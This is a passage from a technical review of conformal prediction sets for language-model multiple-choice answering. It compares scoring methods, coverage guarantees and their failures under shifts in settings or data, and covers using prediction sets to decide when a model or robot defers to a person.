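Sets were smaller in easier subjects, but at the 90% target they contained more than three of the four options on average in 13 of the 16 subjects. In formal logic, college chemistry and machine learning, they were no smaller than sets built from a random score. Overconfidence is an unlikely cause, given the model's low ECE. The sets were large because the model lacked the knowledge to rule options out.

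### Nine model families and two scores

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested open models from nine families on five tasks with 10,000 questions each: academic knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension, commonsense continuations of a text, replies in a dialogue, and summaries. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They used half of the questions for calibration and set the error level to 0.1. A model that could rule out only the two added options would need about 3.6 options per set.

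The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Options per set, LAC | Coverage, LAC | Options per set, APS | Coverage, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 1.64 | 90.7% | 2.70 | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.14 | 90.2% | 2.71 | 93.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.4% | 2.31 | 90.3% | 2.82 | 92.9% |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.22 | 90.2% | 3.61 | 91.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 90.2% | 3.74 | 90.2% |

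Compared with LAC, APS enlarged the sets most for the most accurate model, Qwen-14B. The model answered 91% of the commonsense questions correctly, and its sets for those questions contained 1.01 options on average with LAC and 3.03 with APS. APS coverage was 99.2%. With 5,000 calibration questions, coverage should have been almost exactly 90% unless many scores were tied or options were added to the sets afterwards.

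Ye and colleagues used APS without the random part and added the most probable option to every empty set. When the model is very confident, even its top option can score above the threshold, leaving the set empty until this rule adds the option. That option is usually right, so adding it raises coverage above the target. The threshold also stays high enough to enlarge the sets for less certain questions. This would explain why high confidence in right answers led to both larger sets and excess coverage.

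The choice of score also affects one of the paper's main findings, that a more accurate model can have larger sets. Ye and colleagues give four examples of this reversal, but their main figures average LAC and APS. With LAC alone, three of the four reversals disappear. For example, Qwen-14B answered 91% of the commonsense questions correctly and its LAC sets averaged 1.01 options, while Yi-6B answered 76.5% correctly and its sets averaged 1.53. The fourth reversal, between InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B on summaries, disappears when the two added options are removed.

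Some smaller reversals remain. On summaries, Qwen-7B answered 33% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-7B 42%, but Qwen's LAC sets were slightly smaller (2.93 options against 3.09). The finding therefore holds, as expected if set size depends partly on where the right answer ranks when the model is wrong, but the published examples make the effect look larger than it is.

APS does have one advantage over LAC, at least for InternLM-7B on MMLU. When the set contained one option, the model's chosen answer was right 93% of the time with APS and 80% with LAC. Someone who acts only on one-option sets might therefore prefer APS, although it will probably produce fewer of them.

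### Why instruction tuning can enlarge the sets

Ye and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Llama 2's tuned versions had larger sets than the base models at all three model sizes, whether the prompt used the chat format or the base model's plain format. With the plain format, tuning made the 7B and 13B models more accurate but still enlarged their sets. Falcon also became more accurate and had larger sets after tuning. With the plain format, both sizes of DeepSeek became more accurate, but sets grew only for the smaller model.

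Post-training could enlarge the sets of a model that became more accurate if it makes the model's mistakes more confident, lowering the probability of the right answer on questions the model gets wrong. More frequent mistakes can't explain this growth. Comparing that probability before and after tuning would test the explanation. Ye and colleagues report only average set sizes before and after tuning, and these combine LAC with a version of APS that can enlarge sets when the model is confident and right. Some of the growth may therefore come from APS.

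A test with InternLM-7B counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Ye and colleagues varied the softmax temperature from 0.2, which makes the model very overconfident, to 10, which makes its probabilities almost equal, and set sizes stayed fairly stable. Raising confidence on all questions in this way therefore has little effect on set size. If confident mistakes are responsible, post-training must have changed the probabilities in a way that no single temperature can reproduce, for example by lowering the right answer's probability mainly on questions the model gets wrong.

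Vishwakarma and colleagues compared two models on four-option MMLU questions. A version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra preference training was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (68% against 64%), but its LAC sets were larger at a 95% coverage target, where they averaged 2.94 options against 2.56. The extra training may have enlarged the sets, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

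### Scores trained to keep the sets small

Instead of choosing a formula, Vishwakarma and colleagues trained a score for the purpose. Their method, CP-OPT, looks for the score and threshold that give the smallest average set while still meeting the coverage target. Written for a nonconformity score $s$, a threshold $q$ and the right answer $y^*$, the problem is

$$\min_{s,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\#\{y : s(x,y) \le q\}\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(s(x,y^*) \le q\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

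A neural network can't learn directly from this objective, because an option is either in the set or out of it, and a small change in the score usually changes nothing. CP-OPT therefore replaces the all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (q - s(x,y))}}$$

An option exactly at the threshold counts as half an option. With $\beta = 10$, an option whose score is 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.27, so training can reduce the total by raising that score further. The training loss combines the sum of these counts with a penalty for missing the coverage target, a log loss that rewards high probabilities for right answers, and a small penalty on large network weights.

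The network has only three layers. Its inputs are the language model's scores for the options and the model's internal state just before it answers. After training, a separate sample of calibration questions sets the final threshold, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

Vishwakarma and colleagues compared this score with LAC for three models, three question sets and three numbers of options, at a 95% target. They used the sets to remove unlikely options before asking the model again, but the set sizes are also informative on their own. The table shows a selection of the 27 results.

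| Question set | Model | Options | Options per set, LAC | Options per set, CP-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 7.79 | 6.08 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 10 | 5.53 | 4.90 |
| MMLU | Phi-3 mini | 10 | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Choosing a software tool | Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 10.61 | 10.62 |

In 17 of the 27 settings, the sets became significantly smaller without a significant loss of coverage. In six others, both set size and coverage fell, so the sets shrank partly by leaving out more right answers. The clearest case was Llama 3 8B on four-option TruthfulQA questions, where the average set shrank from 3.34 options to 2.69 and coverage fell from 96.0% to 92.4%.

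Gemma gained the most on MMLU. With CP-OPT, its four-option sets became smaller than Llama's, as one would expect from the more accurate model. Its internal state apparently contained information about the right answer that its token probabilities didn't reflect. The small network trained by Xin and colleagues also used internal states and reduced set sizes even more. Learned scores can therefore offset some of the increase in set size caused by badly distributed probabilities. However, they require access to the model's internals and a second sample of questions with known answers for training.

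### Counting repeated answers

Sampling frequency needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it can fail completely when the model keeps giving the same wrong answers. An option that never appears in the samples gets the worst possible score, 1. If the right answer is missing from the samples for more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold is also 1, and every set contains all the options.

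In *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 one-token answers per question from four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. At an error level of 0.1, the average set contained between 2.43 and 4.00 of the four options, depending on the model and question set. On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, all four models' sets contained every option.

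The results for Qwen2.5 3B on MedQA show how confident mistakes cause this. Its sets contained all four options at every error level up to 0.5, so the right answer must have been missing from all 20 samples on about half the questions or more. At error levels of 0.7 and above, the average set stayed at 0.64 options, which implies that the sets kept only options that appeared in all 20 samples and that the model was unanimous on 64% of questions. The error levels at which the set size changed imply that the model was both unanimous and right on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Its unanimous answers were therefore right only about half to three fifths of the time, although its confidence measured by agreement was 100%.

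Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Llama 3.2 3B on another medical dataset, Ke and colleagues report prediction sets with all four options and a 20% miss rate, which can't both be true. The Qwen figures don't have this problem.

With somewhat larger models, sampling gave smaller sets. Yuanchang Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, also took 20 one-token samples per question and calibrated separately in each subject. At an error level of 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B's sets averaged 1.98 of four options on MMLU and 6.00 of ten on the harder MMLU-Pro. Those of Vicuna 7B, an older model, averaged 2.94 and 7.86. A random score would have kept nine of the ten options on MMLU-Pro, so these sets were informative but still long.

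These figures may not come from counting samples. A count out of 20 has only 21 possible values, so the sets should stop shrinking once only unanimous answers are left, as they did for Qwen. But Yuanchang Ye's averages on MMLU shrink steadily to 0.11 options at an error level of 0.9, so they may come from a finer score, such as token probabilities.

Applying a softmax to the frequencies of sampled answers can make unsampled options less of a problem. Ye and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT models, whose full probabilities weren't available, using 50 sampled answers per question. The softmax gives each unsampled option a small probability that depends on how the samples were divided among the other options. With four options and a temperature of 0.2, an unsampled option gets 0.7% if the samples were unanimous and 3.8% if two options received half each. The set can then include unsampled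 options on questions where the model was divided, without including them on every question. This won't help if the model is unanimously wrong more often than the error level allows.

With this score, GPT-4's sets contained an average of 1.65 of the six options at 82% accuracy, and GPT-3.5's contained 3.05 at 63%. Ye and colleagues also tested Qwen-72B with both sampling and token probabilities. Sampling gave an average set size of 2.43 options and 90.5% coverage, while token probabilities gave 2.33 options and 93.3%. Sampling was slightly worse on both measures but a reasonable substitute.

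Ke and colleagues similarly found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than frequency did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Ashby and colleagues expected this pattern too, but in their review, methods that did not use token probabilities had smaller sets and lower coverage error on average. Their averages combine studies with different models and tasks, and the advantage was larger for open-ended text than for questions with listed options. Comparisons on the same model and questions are better evidence here, so LAC is the sensible default for a model that answers directly and whose token probabilities are available.

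### Models that reason before answering

Repeated sampling is the better choice for a model that reasons before answering. After the reasoning, the letter probabilities mostly reflect the model copying the answer it has already reached, so they contain little information for building a set. Each sample should be a complete new chain of reasoning, because sampling the last letter 20 times after the same chain would produce 20 nearly identical answers.

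In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested this approach on 870 clinical questions from six specialties. They drew 20 long answers per question, changed the order of the options each time, and set a coverage target of 90%. The table compares their three 70-billion-parameter models, with accuracy averaged over the six specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|
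| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 85% | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (general) | 79% | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 75% | 90.1% | 1.40 |

Adding an average of only 0.18 options to the reasoning model's single answer raised the chance of including the right one by about nine percentage points. At least one of its chains of reasoning must often have reached the right answer even when most went wrong. These sets are far smaller than those of Ke and colleagues, but the models are also much larger and more accurate, so reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

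Testoni and Calixto attribute Llama's low coverage to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone shouldn't lower coverage, because the threshold adjusts to it. Chance, a difference between the two groups of questions, or a rule that excludes unsampled options would be better explanations.

The same study also compared confidence measures for two reasoning models. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 for s1.1-32B, while the average token probability over the whole answer had only 0.66 and 0.74. The lower scores are consistent with Welch and colleagues' finding that token probability becomes less informative after reasoning, although this average is not the same measure as the probability of the final letter.

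Testoni and Calixto tested a measure that needs only one answer per question and performed nearly as well as agreement. They counted the words, word pieces and questions in the model's reasoning, and the times "Wait" appeared, then trained a simple regression to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. It reached AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77. But it scores only the chosen answer, and a prediction set needs a score for every option.

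The number of samples limits how well frequency can work. If a share $p$ of a model's chains would end in the right answer, the chance that $N$ independent chains all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If one chain of reasoning in ten would reach an answer, the probability that no sampled chain reaches it is 35% with ten samples and 12% with 20. Fifty samples reduce this to 0.5%, but every calibration question and every new question then requires 50 full chains.

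More samples don't help if all the chains lead to the same wrong answer. This matters more for accurate models, because their users will want lower error levels. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and the user accepts an error level of 2%. If the right answer never appears in the samples on 3% of the calibration questions, a plain frequency score will put every option in every set, even for questions the model always gets right. The user can check for this by counting those calibration questions before using the sets.

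## What the coverage guarantee does not promise

The 90% coverage guarantee applies to an average over every calibration sample the user might have drawn and every question that might come next, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But a user who has already set a threshold wants to know the coverage of that threshold, and a person with one question wants a 90% chance that this particular set contains the right answer. Coverage for a single question, or for one type of question, is called conditional coverage. Because people read "90% coverage" in these different ways, sets can miss the right answer more often than a user expects even when the guarantee holds, and this is much harder to notice than sets that are too large.

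Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes present prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to a common misreading of confidence intervals, in which people apply the 95% confidence level to the one interval they computed.

### One calibration sample

Some calibration samples happen to contain unusually easy questions, which makes the threshold too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage. For each calibration score, take the share of all possible questions whose right answer scores no higher. If there are no ties, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, so its coverage over all future questions is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

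$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

The table shows how much coverage varies between calibration samples at α = 0.1.

| Calibration questions | $k$ | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
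| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Less than 0.01% |

Average coverage is about the same in every row, so the marginal guarantee gives no reason to collect more than 19 calibration questions. The reason to collect more is to reduce the spread around that average. With 19 questions, a user has a one-in-five chance of getting a threshold that covers less than 85% of future questions, and cannot tell from those 19 whether this has happened.

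Kumar and colleagues had as few as 50 calibration questions in some subjects and another 50 or so for testing, and they acknowledge that a single random split may miss the coverage target. With 50 questions in each set, measured coverage would vary across splits with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a result of 84% or 96% would not be unusual.

A user who wants more assurance that their particular threshold gives at least 90% coverage can use a larger calibration score as the threshold. With 50 calibration questions, the usual threshold is the 46th smallest score, and there is a 43% chance that its coverage is below 90%. Using the 49th smallest score reduces that chance to 3%, but raises average coverage to 96%, which makes the prediction sets larger. With 1,000 questions, moving from the 901st smallest score to the 918th also reduces the chance to 3%, but raises average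 coverage only to 91.7%.

These calculations require independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose someone draws 50 calibration questions at random from a fixed pool of 51 and uses the remaining one as the new question. The 51 questions are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the calibration sample determines which question is left, so coverage given that sample is either 0% or 100%.

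### One question

The 90% means little for a single question. The model gives lightning 74% on the nitrogen question, so almost any reasonable threshold will keep it in the set. On another question the model may give the right option 0.1%, and almost every threshold will exclude it. Coverage of 90% is therefore mostly an average over questions whose sets nearly always include the right option and questions whose sets nearly always exclude it.

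Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual question and still produce usefully small sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every question, whatever the source of the questions, it would have to include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. On a four-option test, its sets would contain at least 3.6 options on average, the same as sets built from random scores.

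Their theorem assumes that no exact question ever repeats. Questions made of text can repeat, but the argument needs only a small change:

1. Take any question $x$ that comes up with a small probability $p$, and any wrong option $y$.
2. Imagine a second source of questions, identical to the first except that $y$ is the right answer to $x$.
3. The method must work for the second source too, so there it includes $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time.
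4. The calibration questions can tell the two sources apart only if $x$ is among them, and the chance of that is at most $np$.
5. With the first source, the method therefore includes $y$ with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha - np$.

If $x$ has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and there are 1,000 calibration questions, this probability is at least 89.9%. The same bound holds for every wrong option. The argument does not rule out methods that assume similar questions behave alike, but their guarantee depends on that assumption.

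### Easy and hard subjects

Users can do more about coverage within a subject, a level between the average over all questions and the single question. Suppose half of a user's questions are about marketing and half are about formal logic. The table gives invented probabilities that a model assigns to the right answer, per 100 questions in each subject.

| Probability of the right answer | Marketing | Formal logic |
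|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 90 | 50 |
| 20% to 40% | 5 | 18 |
| 10% to 20% | 3 | 14 |
| 4% to 10% | 1 | 8 |
| Below 4% | 1 | 10 |

If the sets keep every option with a probability of at least 10%, they contain the right answer for 98 of 100 marketing questions and 82 of 100 logic questions. The average is 90%, as guaranteed. But someone who asks only about logic gets a set without the right answer 18% of the time, almost twice the agreed error rate of 10%.

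Calibrating each subject separately brings coverage to 90% in both marketing and logic. The cut-off becomes 40% for marketing and 4% for logic, so the marketing sets get smaller and the logic sets get larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works for any groups fixed in advance, because the calibration questions within a group are still exchangeable with a new question from that group.

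Calibrating each subject separately takes more data. If 1,000 calibration questions are split evenly among 20 subjects, each subject gets 50, and the standard deviation of its coverage is about 4 points, compared with 1 point when all the questions are pooled. Keeping it at 1 point in every subject would take 20,000 questions. At α = 0.1, a subject with fewer than nine calibration questions gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction sets contain every option. The user must also know which group a new question belongs to, which is easy for subjects but not for difficulty, the grouping that matters most here.

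Subjects can differ far more than in this example. Testoni and Calixto measured the accuracy of ten open models in eleven clinical specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly in clinical psychology but 31% in speech-language pathology, where no model scored above 35% on four-option questions. These uniformly low scores might partly reflect a faulty answer key. The small prediction sets described earlier, which averaged 1.18 options for this model, came from six other specialties. A model that is hardly better than chance needs about 3.6 options per set for 90% coverage, so with the threshold from those six specialties, coverage in speech-language pathology could fall far below 90% unless the model also spread its probabilities much more evenly across the options there.

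A user can let the threshold vary with features of the question instead of sorting questions into groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) does this for sets of sampled answers that should contain at least one correct answer. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration prompts and a target miss rate of 10%, sets built with a single threshold missed too often on hard prompts and too rarely on easy ones, while the varying threshold kept the miss rate close to the target at all ten levels of difficulty. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the guarantee covers only averages weighted by the chosen features. The simulation assigned each prompt a difficulty, whereas with real questions the user has to find features that predict it.

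The option letters can also cause uneven coverage. If a model is biased against D, correct answers labeled D get higher nonconformity scores, and the prediction sets leave them out more often. The user can calculate a separate threshold for each letter from the calibration questions whose correct answer had that letter, then compare each option with the threshold for its letter. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the resulting guarantee label-conditional coverage. With four letters, this method requires about four times as many calibration questions for the same precision.

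### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

The marginal guarantee can also fail if the new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. Coverage on the new questions is the share of their right answers that score at or below the threshold set on the calibration questions, and that share can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Kumar and colleagues calibrated LLaMA-13B on one MMLU subject and measured coverage on another. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of the target 90%. Coverage was closer to 90% between related subjects on which the model had similar accuracy, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology.

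The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over 100 random splits doesn't remove the chance involved in which questions a subject contains. If each of the two subjects had about 100 questions, this chance alone would give the result a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. The pair is also an example picked from many. However, the deviations between similar subjects are smaller, which makes a real effect more likely.

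If the calibration questions are harder than the new ones, the threshold is too loose, so coverage rises above the target and the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

Sometimes none of the options is right. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) included this case in their tests in *SHIFT-JEV* by deleting the right option. Coverage on such questions is zero whatever the threshold. The usual calibration questions always have a right option, so calibrating on them can't reveal this problem.

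### The same questions with different settings

Coverage can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two settings of the software that runs the model: the temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2) and the numerical precision. Operators often run a model with 8-bit or 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers to save memory, which slightly changes its scores.

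In the nitrogen question, changing the temperature changes which options are in the set. The earlier threshold of 0.92 keeps every option with a probability of at least 8%. At a temperature of 1, that leaves lightning and air pollution. At 0.5, lightning rises to 94% and air pollution falls to 5%, so only lightning stays. At 2, even the least likely option has 11%, so all four stay. If air pollution had been the right answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have removed it from the set.

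Doula and Mühlhäuser tested twelve configurations, which combined four temperatures with three levels of precision, on eight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four data sets. They used the LAC score and a 90% target. On MMLU-Pro they had 2,500 calibration questions and 8,000 test questions, so an unlucky calibration sample can't explain large gaps.

In the main experiment, the models always answered the test questions at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, while the threshold came from each of the twelve configurations in turn. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models. The last row is calculated from the results for each model.

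| Data set | Same configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, average coverage fell from 90.2% to 63.9%, and all eight models were well below the target. This is probably because the questions are hard for these models, so the right answer often has a probability only just above the cut-off, and a lower temperature pushes it below. On easier tests, the right answer's probability is usually well above the cut-off.

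This result depends heavily on the test temperature. At the same 4-bit precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched thresholds averaged 84.2% across all four test temperatures. The 63.9% figure applies when the model is more confident in use than it was during most of the calibrations. Many of the mismatches are also larger than a careful operator would allow, such as calibrating at a temperature of 2 and answering at 0.5.

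Mismatched thresholds could also push coverage either above or below the target. On DBpedia-14, they gave Qwen2.5 7B an average coverage of 94.6% at a test temperature of 0.5, above the target. Averaged over all four test temperatures, its coverage was 56.7%, and with the worst threshold for each temperature it was 22%. The sets in those worst cases contained 0.22 options on average, so at least 78% of them were empty. This model is very accurate on the task, so a threshold set at a low temperature admits only options with very high probability, and at a higher temperature even the top option is often excluded.

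Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a mismatch in either temperature or precision alone can cause such failures. Their averages don't establish this for precision, because nine of the eleven mismatched configurations in the main experiment also differed in temperature. Temperature is probably the main cause. Coverage with other scores, APS and RAPS, also fell when the configurations differed, although it often started higher.

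If a model becomes more overconfident after calibration, coverage can fall, because the threshold accounts only for the overconfidence the model had at calibration.

### Questions the model has already seen

A related failure happens when the calibration questions were in the model's training data. Hullman and colleagues state that the calibration data must be separate from the training data, but users can rarely check this for a commercial model, and public test sets are easy to find online.

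Suppose the model has memorised a share $m$ of the calibration questions and gives their right answers almost 100%. These questions always fall within the threshold, so all the misses that the threshold allows must come from the others. If the new questions resemble those others, and there are many calibration questions, the error rate on new questions is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-m}$$

as long as $m$ is below $1-\alpha$. With half of the calibration questions memorised, the sets miss the right answer to 20% of new questions instead of 10%. With a fifth memorised, the rate is 12.5%. Moderate contamination therefore does less harm to coverage than the largest changes of temperature.

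Contamination is hard to detect, however. The usual check is to split a public test set at random, calibrate on one half and measure coverage on the other. Both halves contain the same share of memorised questions, so measured coverage will be about 90% whatever that share is. Detecting contamination requires questions the model can't have seen, such as ones written after its training or never published. These are also the best questions for calibration, but someone has to write them and establish the right answers.

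### Updates to the model

The guarantee does not apply to a new version of a model if the threshold was set using the old version's scores. Coverage can fall even when accuracy stays the same, so accuracy is a poor warning sign. In the earlier example, the model is right on 80% of questions and gives the right option a probability of 15% whenever it is wrong, so a threshold of 0.85 always keeps the right answer. If an update lowers that 15% to 0.1%, accuracy is still 80%, but coverage with the old threshold drops from 100% to 80%.

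Updating a model may break the coverage guarantee in practice. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning (further training on new tasks) made coverage collapse before accuracy fell, and recalibrating for each task restored coverage. After each update to their own models, they reserved 160 labelled examples to set new thresholds.

Some changes in the incoming questions can be detected without knowing the right answers. Saeed and colleagues counted how often a model chose each label in windows of 50 decisions and compared this with its earlier choices. This test caught 95% to 99% of changes in how common the labels were, while detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal states missed them. The test suits tasks with fixed categories, such as sorting news by topic. It would probably be much less useful for multiple-choice tests with shuffled options, where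 each letter is correct equally often whatever the subject.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most reliable fix is to recalibrate under the new conditions. This restores the full guarantee but requires questions with known correct answers. If only the settings or the model version changed, the old calibration questions can be reused, and the model just has to be run on them again. If the questions themselves changed, someone has to label new ones.

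When only the mix of questions changed, weighting can save that work. Each calibration question gets a weight $w_i$, equal to how much more common its type is among the new questions than in the calibration sample. The threshold is then the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{n+1}} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $w_{n+1}$ is the weight of the new question. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary threshold.

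In the example with marketing and logic, suppose logic makes up half of the calibration questions but 90% of the new ones. The old cut-off of 10% then covers only 83.6% of the new questions. Weighting the calibration questions to match the new mix, with 1.8 for logic and 0.2 for marketing, lowers the cut-off to slightly above 4% and brings coverage back to 90%. The cut-off becomes less precise, because 1,000 questions with these weights give only about as much precision as 610 unweighted ones. The user also has to know the new mix of subjects, and logic questions must be as hard as before. Weighting can't help with a subject missing from the calibration sample.

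Hullman and colleagues also mention online methods, which loosen the threshold after misses and tighten it after hits. These methods can adapt to a gradual change without anyone describing it, but they need the right answer soon after each question. An exam-practice website would have that answer, but a clinic might wait weeks for it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser compare two simple options for an operator who doesn't know which configuration the model will run in. Pooled calibration calculates one threshold from the combined scores of all configurations. It guarantees the coverage target on average across configurations, provided each is as common in use as in the pool. The other option is to calculate a threshold for each configuration and use the largest, which guarantees the target in every configuration tested.

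They also tried a two-stage method, which first estimates from the model's probabilities which configurations are plausible, then takes the largest threshold among those. The table averages the results of the eight models on MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision. The questions have about 9.5 options on average.

| Method | Coverage at temperature 0.5 | Options per set | Coverage over four temperatures | Options per set |
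|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated for the right configuration | 90.2% | 7.1 | 90.1% | 7.1 |
| Pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 | 89.7% | 7.5 |
| Largest threshold | 91.9% | 7.5 | 97.9% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 97.1% | 8.6 | 99.3% | 9.2 |

Pooled calibration has the same weakness as using a single threshold for both marketing and logic questions. Its average coverage is almost exactly on target, but coverage is only 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5. It suits an operator whose settings vary from question to question, but one who settles on a low temperature will get less coverage than the average suggests.

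The largest threshold still met the coverage target at a temperature of 0.5 and made the sets only slightly larger there. Over all four temperatures, its sets contained 8.9 options on average, while random scores would require about 9.3 options for the same coverage. The two-stage method was even more conservative because it divides the 10% error allowance between its stages. For Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, it reached 100% coverage by keeping practically every option, so an operator who can find out the model's settings should calibrate for those settings instead.

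## Using prediction sets to decide when a model should defer

The simplest way to use prediction sets for deferral is the singleton rule. If the set contains exactly one option, the model answers with it; otherwise it defers. With the 19 calibration questions used earlier, the model would answer the nitrogen question with "lightning" at an error level of 0.20. At 0.10 it would defer, because the set would also contain "air pollution".

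### Robots that ask before acting

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this rule to decide when a robot should ask a person. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, turns the choice of the next action into a multiple-choice question:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, for an action not listed.
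2. The model gives each letter a probability, and a threshold from 400 calibration scenarios determines the prediction set.
3. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

If the person always picks correctly, a plan fails only when the set leaves out the right action, so the share of successful plans is at least the coverage target. For tasks with several steps, the researchers scored each calibration task by the step where the right action had the lowest probability, so that the target applies to the whole task.

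KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a fixed level, which was chosen so that both methods would plan equally well.

| Task | Method | Plans right | Help from a person | Options per set |
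|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps | 1.72 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps | 2.04 |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | None | – |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of trials | 2.22 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 81% of trials | 2.38 |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | None | – |

KnowNo met both targets with less help than Simple Set, but it still needed a lot. In the sorting task, a person had to step in at least once in 92% of trials. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, 87% of kitchen plans were still right, but the rate of help rose to 86%. A worse model therefore takes more of the person's time without lowering the success rate.

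Much of KnowNo's success in the kitchen came from asking for help often. If a person had named the right action on a random 67% of trials, and the robot had acted alone on the rest, about 87% of plans would also have been right (67% plus 62% of the other 33%). This comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because its helper could only choose from the prediction set. Still, the kitchen result is little evidence that the robot asked at the right moments.

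### Why 90% coverage does not make the answers 90% right

Coverage is an average over all sets, and the model answers only when the set is a singleton. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, the sets miss the right answer on 100 of them, and 400 sets are singletons. In the worst case all 100 misses are singletons, so 25% of the model's answers are wrong. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{singleton}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{singleton})}$$

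when the sets miss at the rate α. With 800 singletons, the limit would be 12.5%. With 100 or fewer, it would be 100%, which is no limit at all. The real error rate can be much lower, because sets with two or three options can also miss. If 60 of the 100 misses were in such sets, only 40 of the 400 answers would be wrong.

In the kitchen, plans failed in 13% of trials and the robot acted alone in 33%. As many as 39% of the actions it took alone could therefore have been wrong, which is about its error rate when it never asked for help. Similarly, InternLM-7B's LAC singletons were right only 80% of the time on MMLU, below the 90% coverage target.

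With two options, such as true and false, the error rate follows exactly. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, start from the fact that an empty set always misses and a set with both options never does. All other misses must be singletons, so

$$\alpha = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{singleton}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{singleton})$$

and therefore

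$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{singleton}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{singleton})}$$

Suppose a user sets α to 0.1 and gets 20 empty sets and 500 singletons on 1,000 true-or-false questions. About 100 of the sets should miss the right answer, including all 20 empty ones. The other 80 or so should be singletons that contain the wrong answer, or about 16% of the 500. The user can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the 1,000 questions.

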